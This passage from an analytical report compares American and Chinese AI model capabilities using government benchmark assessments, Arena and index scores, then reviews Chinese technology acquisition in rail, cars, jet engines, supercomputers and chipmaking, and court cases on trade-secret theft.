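The US government's measurements come from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about eight months behind. It tested the model on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held out, meaning their tasks were not public. One was PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and the other was a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

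To combine the results, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method for grading exams whose questions differ in difficulty. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fitted θ and δ to the observed results, weighting the five domains equally. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

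DeepSeek V4 Pro may not have been China's best model at the time. *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, put it at 52 on the company's own index, two points below Kimi K2.6, which had come out within days of it. If that ranking is right, the best Chinese model lagged by somewhat less than eight months.

By the summer CAISI was finding shorter lags. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model that another Beijing company released in June. CAISI found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cybersecurity capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

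The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 tests of narrow cybersecurity skills. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute put the leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was longer when a model had to combine many skills. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

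Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test on 41 browser vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any code it chose, whereas the best models did so in 20 cases on average. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

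| Chinese model | Test | American match | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K2.6 | Epoch index | Gemini 3 Pro | 5 months | Calculated from Epoch AI data |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow cybersecurity tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months | UK AISI, in Clark |
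| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | Between two models | 1.2–1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch index, preliminary score | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 months | scaling01 |

The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. In November 2025 CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, against Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older. The Chinese model did worse on all three tests of cybersecurity and software engineering and better on both mathematics tests.

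### Why 2.7% and eight months can both be right

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at only 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. According to Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 led in March 2026 with 1,503 points, 2.7% (about 39 points) more than the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0.

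Arena scores work like Elo ratings in chess. A model that leads by d points should win a share of votes equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 39-point lead gives 56%, so users would prefer the Chinese model's answer in 44 of every 100 comparisons.

Expressing such a lead as a percentage is misleading because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing any predicted vote.

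CAISI's scores use the same spacing, so a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance.

The contrast with Arena arises partly from comparing different models, since GPT-5.5 is stronger than Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 also scored 999 in CAISI's tests, a lead of 199 points over DeepSeek V4 Pro that multiplies the odds by about three. The type of task matters too, because two models can both answer an everyday question well, so people then vote on style, while only one of them may complete a hard programming task.

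A small gap in Arena scores can still mean a lag of several months. In February 2025 the American model o1 scored about 1,406, 0.4% ahead of DeepSeek's R1 at 1,400. The American score then rose by 97 points in 13 months, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, Stanford's 39-point gap equals about five months. The conversion is rough because it assumes that an Arena point meant the same in both years, but the result is close to the lags that Epoch and CAISI measured.

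Percentages from different scales cannot be combined into a trend. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Bloomberg's series shows the gap shrinking, but comparing its 6% for June with Stanford's 2.7% for March would suggest that the gap had doubled.

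### Objections to the measurements

CAISI belongs to the department that administers the export controls, and outsiders cannot rerun its private tests, so readers might suspect it of favouring American models. It is somewhat reassuring that CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on a public science test to check that it was running the model correctly. It also tested GLM-5.2 using a mathematics prompt supplied by the developer, without which the model's scores were 5 to 10% lower.

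The results also count against the suspicion, because the widest gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 was on a public test, CTF-Archive. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of its hacking puzzles, and CAISI estimated from a sample that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve 32%. The gap was 39 percentage points, compared with 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2, the two held-out tests.

The difficulty of the tests explains much of the pattern. On the three mathematics tests, GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97%. When the leading model is close to full marks, a test cannot measure how far ahead that model is. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a widely used science benchmark, from its index in September for this reason.

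Developers can also tune their models to public benchmarks, which raises scores without an equal gain in ability. GLM-5.2's software engineering scores fit this pattern. It scored 75% on the public SWE-Bench Verified, against 87% for Claude Opus 4.8, but 42% against 61% on the private PortBench. The tests cover different kinds of work, however, so the wider gap on PortBench does not prove tuning. Clark thought Kimi K3 also showed signs of tuning, because it was brittle despite its exceptional scores.

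Selective reporting has a similar effect and is easier to establish. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tested vision or the model's work as an agent, and none tested cybersecurity or advanced mathematics. Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, in preliminary results on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of hard mathematics problems.

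Comparing release dates may also understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. If Chinese laboratories released their models as soon as they finished them, the lag would be about six weeks longer when measured by completion dates instead of release dates. Outsiders do not know how long Chinese laboratories wait before releasing a model, so they cannot make this correction reliably.

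When an American lab holds back a much stronger model, it affects the gap in points more than the backward-looking lag. Kimi K3's lag is counted from the date an American model first reached its level, and a secret model far above that level doesn't change that date. In July scaling01 argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably finished two models, GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, that would end talk of parity. Both had been released by late October, when GPT-6 Astra scored 11 points above the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index.

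Buyers also care about price, so a cheap model may be the better purchase even if it is six months behind. In April, price favoured China. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, and found the Chinese model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, it cost between 53% less and 41% more than the American model.

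By December, at least some leading Chinese models had lost their cost advantage. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at $1.01 a task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

Cost also depends on how long a model works on each task. In October Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting, for $0.98 a task, and 58 at its highest, for $10.04. That 23-point difference was larger than the gap between the two countries, so a fair comparison has to state the effort setting.

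### From near-parity in July to a wider gap in December

In April 2026 the best Chinese models were six points behind GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 came third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Chinese lag on that index fell to between five and seven weeks. By scaling01's count, 58% of the index consisted of coding and agent tasks, which were Kimi K3's strengths. On Epoch's broader index, Kimi K3 was about five months behind. It was therefore close to the best American models in some kinds of work, mainly coding, but not in AI capability as a whole.

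Reports that the gap was closing continued into the autumn. In September a Mozilla report put open Chinese models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On 9 October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), an article in the state newspaper, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

Less than three weeks later, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the fifth version of its index, in which tests with private tasks or answers made up 60% of the weight. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had trailed the leader by three points on the previous version. It trailed by 12 on the new one, scoring 46 against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

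The models had not changed, so this entire increase came from the tests. The new version was more private and harder, and it gave more weight to scientific research and complex programming. The published scores do not separate the effects of these changes. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leaders most on difficult exam questions (37% against 68%) and scientific research tasks (34% against 63%), but it had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line.

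The gap then widened on the new index itself, so a change of test cannot explain it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released stronger models in November. By 8 December the best American score had risen from 58 to 65, with Claude Fable 5.2 in first place, while the best Chinese score had risen from 46 to 47. Huxiu puts the gap at 18 points and reports that no Chinese model remained in the top ten. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored ten points more than its predecessor, but most of that gain only brought Z.ai closer to its Chinese rivals.

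Six weeks is a short period, and a gap is usually widest just after the leaders release new models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory makes an advance, others work out how it did so, and the gap closes. The paper divides AI development into three periods and finds that open models took about half as long to catch up in each period as in the one before. The gap of December 2026 could be the start of another such cycle, or it could last if the American laboratories have begun to improve their models faster than others can reproduce them.

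Nobody can yet say how many months the 18 points represent. Globaia notes that Artificial Analysis rescored only the newest models on the fifth version of its index, so the index does not show when an American model would first have reached 47. Epoch's four-month average and CAISI's six-month estimate for GLM-5.2 both predate the November releases. Ahmed (2026) warned on 27 November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, of a lag of up to nine months, which would be close to CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April.

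Even an exact measurement of the lag would not explain why Chinese models trail. Ahmed attributes the pressure on Chinese laboratories to export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). All three were present at the same time. A steady lag of seven months could mean that Chinese laboratories do their own research with too little compute, or that they take seven months to copy American advances.

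## What industry histories show about buying, copying and denial

AI models are too recent to show whether a follower that relies on foreign technology eventually catches up, but older industries have longer records. China entered high-speed rail and car making by buying foreign technology, and took decades to copy fighter engines. It also built the world's fastest supercomputer from its own processors a year after the US cut off its supply of Intel processors. The Soviet Union copied American computers for more than twenty years and never caught up.

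### High-speed rail

In 2004 China's Ministry of Railways invited foreign manufacturers to bid for fast trains on condition that they work with a Chinese factory and transfer the technology. Alstom of France, Bombardier of Canada and a Japanese group led by Kawasaki won orders. Siemens of Germany asked for too much and won nothing, but it returned in 2005 with a lower price and got an order for 60 trains. Under Kawasaki's contract, also for 60 trains, Kawasaki delivered three complete and six as kits, and its Chinese partner, Sifang, built the other 51.

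The ministry had great bargaining power because it was the only buyer for what became the world's largest high-speed network, and four foreign groups could supply it. Chinese factories also had the capacity to absorb foreign technology, since a train of Chinese design had exceeded 300 kilometres an hour in tests in 2002. By 2010 Sifang was producing a faster train developed from Kawasaki's design, and Kawasaki objected when Chinese firms planned to patent such technology abroad. The Fuxing trains, built to Chinese standards, entered service in 2017.

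Chinese manufacturers went on importing axle bearings for years after they could build the rest of the train. Learning to run the whole system safely also took longer than learning to build trains. In July 2011 two trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people, and investigators blamed badly designed Chinese signalling equipment and poor management.

### What joint ventures taught Chinese carmakers

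Foreign carmakers that wanted to produce in China had to form a joint venture with a Chinese company and could own no more than half of it. To measure what the Chinese partners learned, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) compares the partners' own-brand cars with those of Chinese firms that had no joint venture.

An earlier draft, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (2023), explains the method, which uses ratings of breakdowns and driver satisfaction for nearly every model made in China from 2001 to 2014. BMW's joint venture with Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with First Auto Works makes fuel-efficient ones. If the Chinese partners learn from the foreign firms, Brilliance's own cars should be relatively good on engines and First Auto Works' on fuel. Because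 the test compares a car's strengths with its own weaknesses, the result does not depend on whether the best foreign firms chose the best partners.

The Chinese partners learned only a little from their joint ventures. When a joint venture's model scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, its partner's own models scored 0.087 standard deviations higher on that aspect than other Chinese cars. Over the period, the breakdown rate of domestic cars fell by more than 75%. They broke down 65% more often than joint-venture cars at the start and 33% more often at the end. In the published version, Bai and colleagues attribute 8.3% of the partners' improvement to their link with a foreign firm.

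Knowledge reached the partners mostly through workers and parts suppliers. According to the 2023 draft, extra hiring from the joint ventures could explain up to 54% of the effect, and shared suppliers up to 65%. The two overlap, so they cannot be added. Formal sales of technology hardly mattered. Of more than 10,000 patent transfers in the industry, only 27 came from a joint venture.

Cars could be a special case, but *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) covers manufacturing as a whole from 1998 to 2007. Foreign investors tended to pick Chinese firms that were already large, productive and innovative, so simply comparing partners with other firms would exaggerate the benefit. Jiang and colleagues instead used difference-in-differences and found that forming a joint venture raised the Chinese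 partner's productivity by 7.3% and its patent applications by about 5%.

The productivity estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 1 to 14%. A second method, which allows the effect to vary between firms, gave 15%. Partners of American investors gained 12.7%, against 6.5% for partners of other investors, but the margins of error are too wide to establish that American investors taught more.

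These figures leave out what firms outside the joint venture learned. Before 2002, each percentage point of an industry's sales held by joint ventures was associated with about 0.9% higher productivity at other Chinese firms in the industry. From 2002 the figure was about 1.5%. Firms therefore learned more after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001 and dropped the joint-venture requirement for many activities. Jiang and colleagues think foreign companies brought better technology once they had less reason to fear losing it. They report in *China's Joint Venture Policy and the International Transfer of Technology* (2019), a summary of an earlier draft, that wholly foreign-owned companies spread about as much knowledge as joint ventures did.

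A third study produced a much larger number. In *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo*, Prescott (2015) summarises an economic model, built with Thomas Holmes and Ellen McGrattan, in which transfers from foreign firms account for more than half of the technology that Chinese firms owned in 2010. The three economists inferred from investment flows how much technology foreign companies must have handed over to enter the market, rather than counting actual transfers. They also estimated that the policy left advanced countries with about 5% less technical knowledge, because invention was less profitable when China took a share.

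The estimates conflict less than they appear to. Prescott's figure covers all technology that came from foreigners, while the 8.3% covers only what a carmaker gained from having its own foreign partner, beyond what every Chinese carmaker learned from foreign companies in the country. China could therefore have learned a great deal from foreign carmakers but gained little from forcing them into joint ventures.

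Tesla's experience supports that reading. The company opened a wholly owned factory in Shanghai. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that local suppliers came to provide more than 95% of the factory's parts and that many of them now also supply Tesla's competitors. It adds that most of Tesla's early Chinese employees reportedly work for rival Chinese firms.

### When transfer is forced

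A transfer can fairly be called "forced" when a government makes it a condition of entry and the company has no other way in. The car rule meets that test, because the 50% limit was law and every foreign carmaker in Bai and colleagues' data was at the limit. The rail contracts are less clear, because the ministry openly set its terms and bidders competed to accept them, though Siemens's experience shows what a company could lose by refusing. Each company had reason to agree as long as it expected a competitor to agree, even if all of them would have done better by refusing together.

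China has been bound since 2001 not to demand technology in return for market access, so later cases depend on informal pressure. In 2019 a fifth of the companies surveyed by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China said they felt compelled to transfer technology, up from a tenth two years earlier. The American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai found a similar share, 21%, in 2018, and 44% among aerospace companies. These surveys miss companies that refused and stayed out of China, and some members may have kept quiet, since Prescott describes silence about the terms as a condition of entry. But the surveys may also count companies that felt compelled by partners who were only bargaining hard.

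Most companies in both surveys reported no such pressure, and those that gave up technology usually kept part of its value. In Prescott's patent data, the Chinese partner's name almost never appears on the foreign version of a jointly owned Chinese patent. General Motors could therefore share a design with its partner SAIC without competing against it in the United States. Prescott calls the policy a kind of tax, collected in technology. Wolfgang Keller, one of Jiang's co-authors, told the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which campaigns for trade protection, that American claims of technology "piracy" seemed exaggerated to him, because companies got valuable access to the Chinese market in return.

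### Combat aircraft and jet engines

Weapons makers rarely sell their best designs to a rival, so China has relied more on copying. In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that copying has become much harder since the late nineteenth century because weapons have become much more complex. They compare Imperial Germany's attempt to match British battleships between 1890 and 1915 with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters.

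Gady's interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way* (2019) explains why a stolen design may not be enough to copy a product. The design may be out of date or incomplete, and it may not show how to make a material or fit the parts together. Tiny errors, such as an impurity in a cast turbine blade or a cooling hole of slightly the wrong width, can then destroy the product. Even a perfect part can corrode because of the metal next to it. Thousands of people each know only part of how to avoid such errors, so hiring or bribing one engineer gains little.

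The Gillis chose China because, if copying works, it should have worked there. China had foreign investment and enormous trade, spied extensively, and had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade. Yet Mauro Gilli reported that in 2019 its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests.

The Gillis' comparison with Germany is weaker. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that the British battleship *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technologies, whereas stealth needed new research. A closer modern equivalent to the *Dreadnought* would be precision-guided weapons, which China seems to have mastered better than stealth. The difference between the two cases may therefore come as much from the kind of technology as from the period. The article also notes that the Gillis leave out legal barriers such as export controls, which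 might explain part of China's difficulty.

Engines are a good test of the argument because China had legal help making them. In 1976 Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make its Spey engine. *Powering Proliferation* (Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues) reports that observers expected Chinese production in about ten years, but the line did not produce domestically made engines until 2013. China had drawings and machines from a willing seller, so a lack of documents cannot explain why this took 37 years.

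Western governments embargoed arms sales to China after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, and China turned to Russia. Russia supplied a licence for the Su-27 fighter, whole assembly lines and engineers to advise in the factories. China copied technology from the aircraft without permission and used it as the basis of its own WS-10 engine. It also kept buying finished Russian engines, four in 2001 and 45 a year by 2011. The purchases let the air force fly modern fighters while Chinese engineers learned, and they weakened the effect of the Western embargo.

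China's record with fighter engines has been much better since 2019. Air Power Asia's *Why China Pulled Ahead of India in Fighter Jet Engine Race* (2026) dates the improvement to the WS-10B, which China began fitting to its J-10C fighter that year. The J-10C has only one engine, so an engine failure in flight usually destroys the aircraft, and an air force would not fit it with an engine it distrusted. According to TWZ's *Our Best Look Yet At China’s J-20A Fighter With WS-15 Engines*, all of China's main frontline combat aircraft used Chinese engines by 2024.

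The newer WS-15, which China began developing in the 1990s, reportedly produced at least 36,000 pounds of thrust in prototype, slightly more than the engine of the American F-22. Army Recognition's *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the manufacturer released pictures of a J-20A stealth fighter that appeared to have WS-15s and wore the primer typical of production aircraft. Newdick's *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (2026) reports that the J-20A made its flying debut on 4 December at the rehearsal for the Zhuhai air show, and that the J-20 fleet was growing fast by then.

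The durability of Chinese engines has improved less than their thrust. Holderness and colleagues, whose evidence runs to about 2022, estimate that Chinese engines last at most a quarter as long as Western ones. They add that Chinese factories still imported the most complex machine tools. In 2026 Air Power Asia still rated the WS-10B less reliable than the Russian engine it replaced.

The Gillis argued that imitation had become slow, not impossible, and that no amount of political will could replace experience. The WS-15 fits that argument, having taken roughly thirty years to go from its start to apparent production. Their reassurance to Washington has held up less well. Despite falling short on engine durability, China now has a large fleet of stealth fighters with engines that may match American thrust, about two decades after the F-22 entered service.

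### Soviet mainframes and Chinese supercomputers

CoCom's Cold War controls restricted sales of fast computers to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government had capable designers, but their machines could not share software. In the late 1960s the government chose to build a family of computers that would run programs written for IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the country's best scientific computer, opposed the plan because he thought it would keep Soviet engineers permanently behind.

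The first Soviet copies of IBM's System/360 appeared in 1972, two years after IBM announced a successor. Soviet engineers had obtained manuals and software and reproduced the design well enough to run IBM programs. They had much more trouble making reliable chips and disk drives and maintaining the machines, which depended on factory practice. Later generations also trailed IBM's by years.

It is hard to say how much of that lag CoCom caused. The planned economy may also have contributed, because factories were rewarded for the number of machines they shipped and customers could not switch suppliers when a machine broke down. In Japan, Fujitsu and Hitachi also built IBM-compatible computers, which competed with IBM's own by the 1980s. But these companies had demanding customers as well as access to Western components and markets, so comparing them with Soviet factories cannot separate the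 effect of the controls from that of the planned economy.

The American ban of 2015 was much narrower. That February, the Commerce Department put China's National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List because it believed their machines were used for nuclear weapons work. Intel could not get a licence to supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer.

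In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with about 41,000 processors of Chinese design. It ran the standard speed test at 93 petaflops (quadrillion operations a second), almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2. The ban did not start the Sunway programme, though it may have brought it money and prestige. An earlier Sunway machine had used Chinese processors in 2011, and the 16 months between the ban and TaihuLight were too short to design a processor and build such a computer. Opponents of export controls still often cite TaihuLight as proof that denial backfires.

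TaihuLight's memory was slow, however, so it came in behind the Intel-based Tianhe-2 on a second test, which moves more data and more closely resembles many scientific programs. Tianhe-2, the machine Washington had targeted, was not upgraded until about 2018, when it received Chinese accelerators in place of Intel's. The ban had delayed the upgrade by about three years.

China could make that substitute partly because the ban covered finished processors but left most of the supply chain open. Chinese designers could still use foreign design software, and the defence university kept buying Cadence's until 2021, although those sales were illegal. The controls that began in 2022 cover more of the chain, including chipmaking equipment, so the events of 2016 are a poor guide to their effect.

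### From trains and engines to lithography

Where China succeeded in these cases, the state guaranteed a market and paid for development over many years, Chinese firms already had engineers who could learn, and at least one foreign supplier was willing to sell. When the West stopped selling China aircraft engines, Russia supplied them. The Soviet computer industry also had state money and good engineers, but it had much less access to foreign suppliers, and its customers could not reject its products.

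A handful of famous cases cannot show how often each route works. People write about high-speed rail because China succeeded so visibly, and about jet engines because China struggled for so long to master them, while middling results get less attention. Governments also restricted the technologies they thought hardest to replace, so those would probably have taken China longer to master even without controls.

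CSIS reaches a similar conclusion about chipmaking equipment, that a product's complexity predicts Chinese progress better than the presence of export controls does. The United States put no export controls on the machines that make solar cells, and China now dominates production of those machines. Many of them resemble simpler versions of the machines that process silicon wafers for chips, and the Chinese company Naura makes both kinds.

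Lithography technology is harder for China to buy than rail technology was. China could make four train makers compete for its orders, but only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept it from delivering any to China. Kawasaki taught a Chinese partner to build its trains, but no foreign company has done the same with these machines. Chinese carmakers could start with cheap cars and improve them, but a lithography machine that prints slightly out of line can ruin every chip on the wafer.

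In these respects lithography is closer to the jet engine, which has thousands of exacting parts and depends on tacit knowledge. But Chinese factories might put an inferior lithography machine to use much earlier than an air force could accept an inferior engine, because a poor machine wastes silicon and time but doesn't risk killing a pilot. A government that cares more about independence than cost can pay for that waste.

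China's ambitious 2015 plan called for domestic production of advanced deep ultraviolet machines before 2025 and of extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030. When the research firm Bernstein reviewed the plan in September 2024, it expected China to beat its targets for chip design and manufacturing but thought it might miss those for equipment and materials. As with engines and trains, China was finding the parts and tools behind the finished product the hardest to replace.

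## What court cases and espionage studies show about theft

Theft can in principle supply what no foreign company will sell, such as the process for making a jet engine or an advanced memory chip. Court records show that people have stolen American technology for Chinese companies, and in some cases for the Chinese state. The evidence on how common such theft is and how much it has helped Chinese industry is much weaker.

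### What the lists of cases count

A list that CSIS compiled from public sources contains 224 reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. Besides commercial spying, it covers military and political spying, including intrusions into both 2008 presidential campaigns. It leaves out smuggling, spying on American companies inside China, and more than 1,200 lawsuits by American companies over intellectual property. The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) used 274 cases, but those came from all over the world.

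Among incidents where CSIS could identify the people responsible and their purpose, 54% targeted commercial technology and 29% targeted military technology. Chinese military or government employees took part directly in 49%, private Chinese citizens carried out 41%, and 10% involved other people, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. For hacking, the evidence of state involvement often comes from American officials or security companies, because the accused stay in China and never face trial.

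CSIS considers hacking China's preferred method. It accounted for 46% of incidents, partly because the list includes political and military targets. In the chip cases, most of the accused were current or former employees of the victim. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from another Washington think tank, treats insider theft and hacking as parts of one "espionage ecosystem".

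The CSIS entries vary in quality. The engineer Hao Zhang appears twice, for his accusation in 2015 and his conviction in 2020, and a theft of space shuttle data from NASA appears in almost the same words under April 2005 and April 2006. In another entry, David Yen Lee took secrets from the American paint company Valspar for a new job in the Shanghai office of Nippon Paint, a Japanese company.

Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, built a stricter dataset of 164 attempts to steal companies' proprietary information. They searched court filings, Justice Department announcements, news reports and other researchers' lists, and checked each case by hand. They attribute 129 of the attempts (79%) to China. In 126 of the 164, the information reached its intended recipient. Thieves targeted the semiconductor industry most often, and in more than half of the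 attempts the victim was one of the three largest listed companies in its field.

Both lists contain only thefts that someone detected and made public. If thieves rob 100 companies every year and a new enforcement campaign raises the number of thefts discovered from ten to 20, the recorded cases double even though theft has not changed. American enforcement did change in this way. Kao and Tadepalli cite a legal scholar's finding that people of Chinese descent made up 17% of defendants under the Economic Espionage Act in 1997–2008 and 52% in 2009–2015. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme aimed at theft for China that brought many of its cases against academics.

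Other thefts never appear on the lists. Passman (2014), the head of an organisation that campaigns against trade-secret theft, told the US Senate that companies often hesitate to report a loss for fear of damaging their reputation. Prosecutors also find it easier to charge an engineer in the United States than an official in China. The lists may therefore overstate the share of theft by individuals acting for themselves, and they cannot show whether total theft has risen or fallen.

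### Chip and AI cases in court

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences. Theft of trade secrets covers taking a company's secrets for someone else's commercial benefit. Economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison, requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for it. Neither offence requires prosecutors to show that anyone made a product from the stolen material, so a conviction often doesn't establish whether anyone did.

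Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that join thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. Prosecutors argued that Ding wanted them for a start-up in China. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

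The jury accepted that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, but the verdict does not establish that the government ordered the theft or received the files, or that anyone in China used them to build a computing cluster.

The Micron case looked more closely at who had received stolen technology, but the main charge failed. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company, hired the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC to help it develop memory chips. Observers once expected Fujian Jinhua to challenge the market leaders (Cheng and Li, 2020, *Taiwan’s UMC to Pay $60m Fine to Settle US Trade Secrets Case*). In 2018 American prosecutors accused both companies and three individuals of stealing memory designs from Micron, and the Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List. American equipment suppliers withdrew their engineers, and the factory could not begin mass production as planned.

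UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret. It paid $60 million and agreed to help the prosecution, and in return the Justice Department dropped the other charges, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage, according to UMC (2020). But in February 2024 a federal judge found Fujian Jinhua not guilty because prosecutors had not proved that it misappropriated Micron's data. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* called the verdict a setback for the American campaign against Chinese theft.

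A Micron secret had reached UMC, but the court did not find that Fujian Jinhua, the Chinese company, had stolen it. The CSIS list still states as fact that three people stole Micron's designs "for the benefit of China". The export control hurt Fujian Jinhua more than the prosecution did, and it took effect more than five years before the verdict.

An older civil case gives clearer evidence that stolen secrets were used. In 2009 a California jury found that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had misused TSMC's trade secrets. SMIC settled by agreeing to pay $200 million and give TSMC shares. SMIC was already making chips for customers, so it had the factories and engineers to use what it took. It still remained years behind TSMC.

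The latest large TSMC case led to a Japanese company, although suspicion first fell on China. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer and two others with taking secrets about TSMC's 2-nanometre process. The engineer had moved to Tokyo Electron, which makes chipmaking equipment. According to the indictment, the purpose was to improve Tokyo Electron's etching machines so that TSMC would buy more of them. Prosecutors later charged the company's Taiwanese subsidiary too.

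South Korean cases come closest to linking theft to a Chinese product. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory technology to the Chinese company ChangXin Memory Technologies. That December prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung staff, in a related case, alleging that ChangXin had used Samsung's process to begin mass-producing a new generation of memory in 2023.

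If the courts accept that account, it will be strong evidence that theft helped a Chinese chipmaker catch up. But the prosecutors also say that ChangXin hired people who had developed memory at Samsung. A memory process has hundreds of steps, with settings that suit particular machines. A company with different machines has to find new settings, and experienced engineers have the tacit knowledge to do that.

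Export controls on chipmaking equipment make some stolen information less useful. A stolen file that describes how to run an American etching machine is worth much less to a factory that cannot buy the machine.

### Hacking before and after the 2015 agreement

In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American power, metals and solar companies. Beijing said the United States had fabricated the facts and that the Chinese government and military had never taken part in stealing trade secrets online. It has repeated such denials since and accuses Washington of hypocrisy, citing the American surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013.

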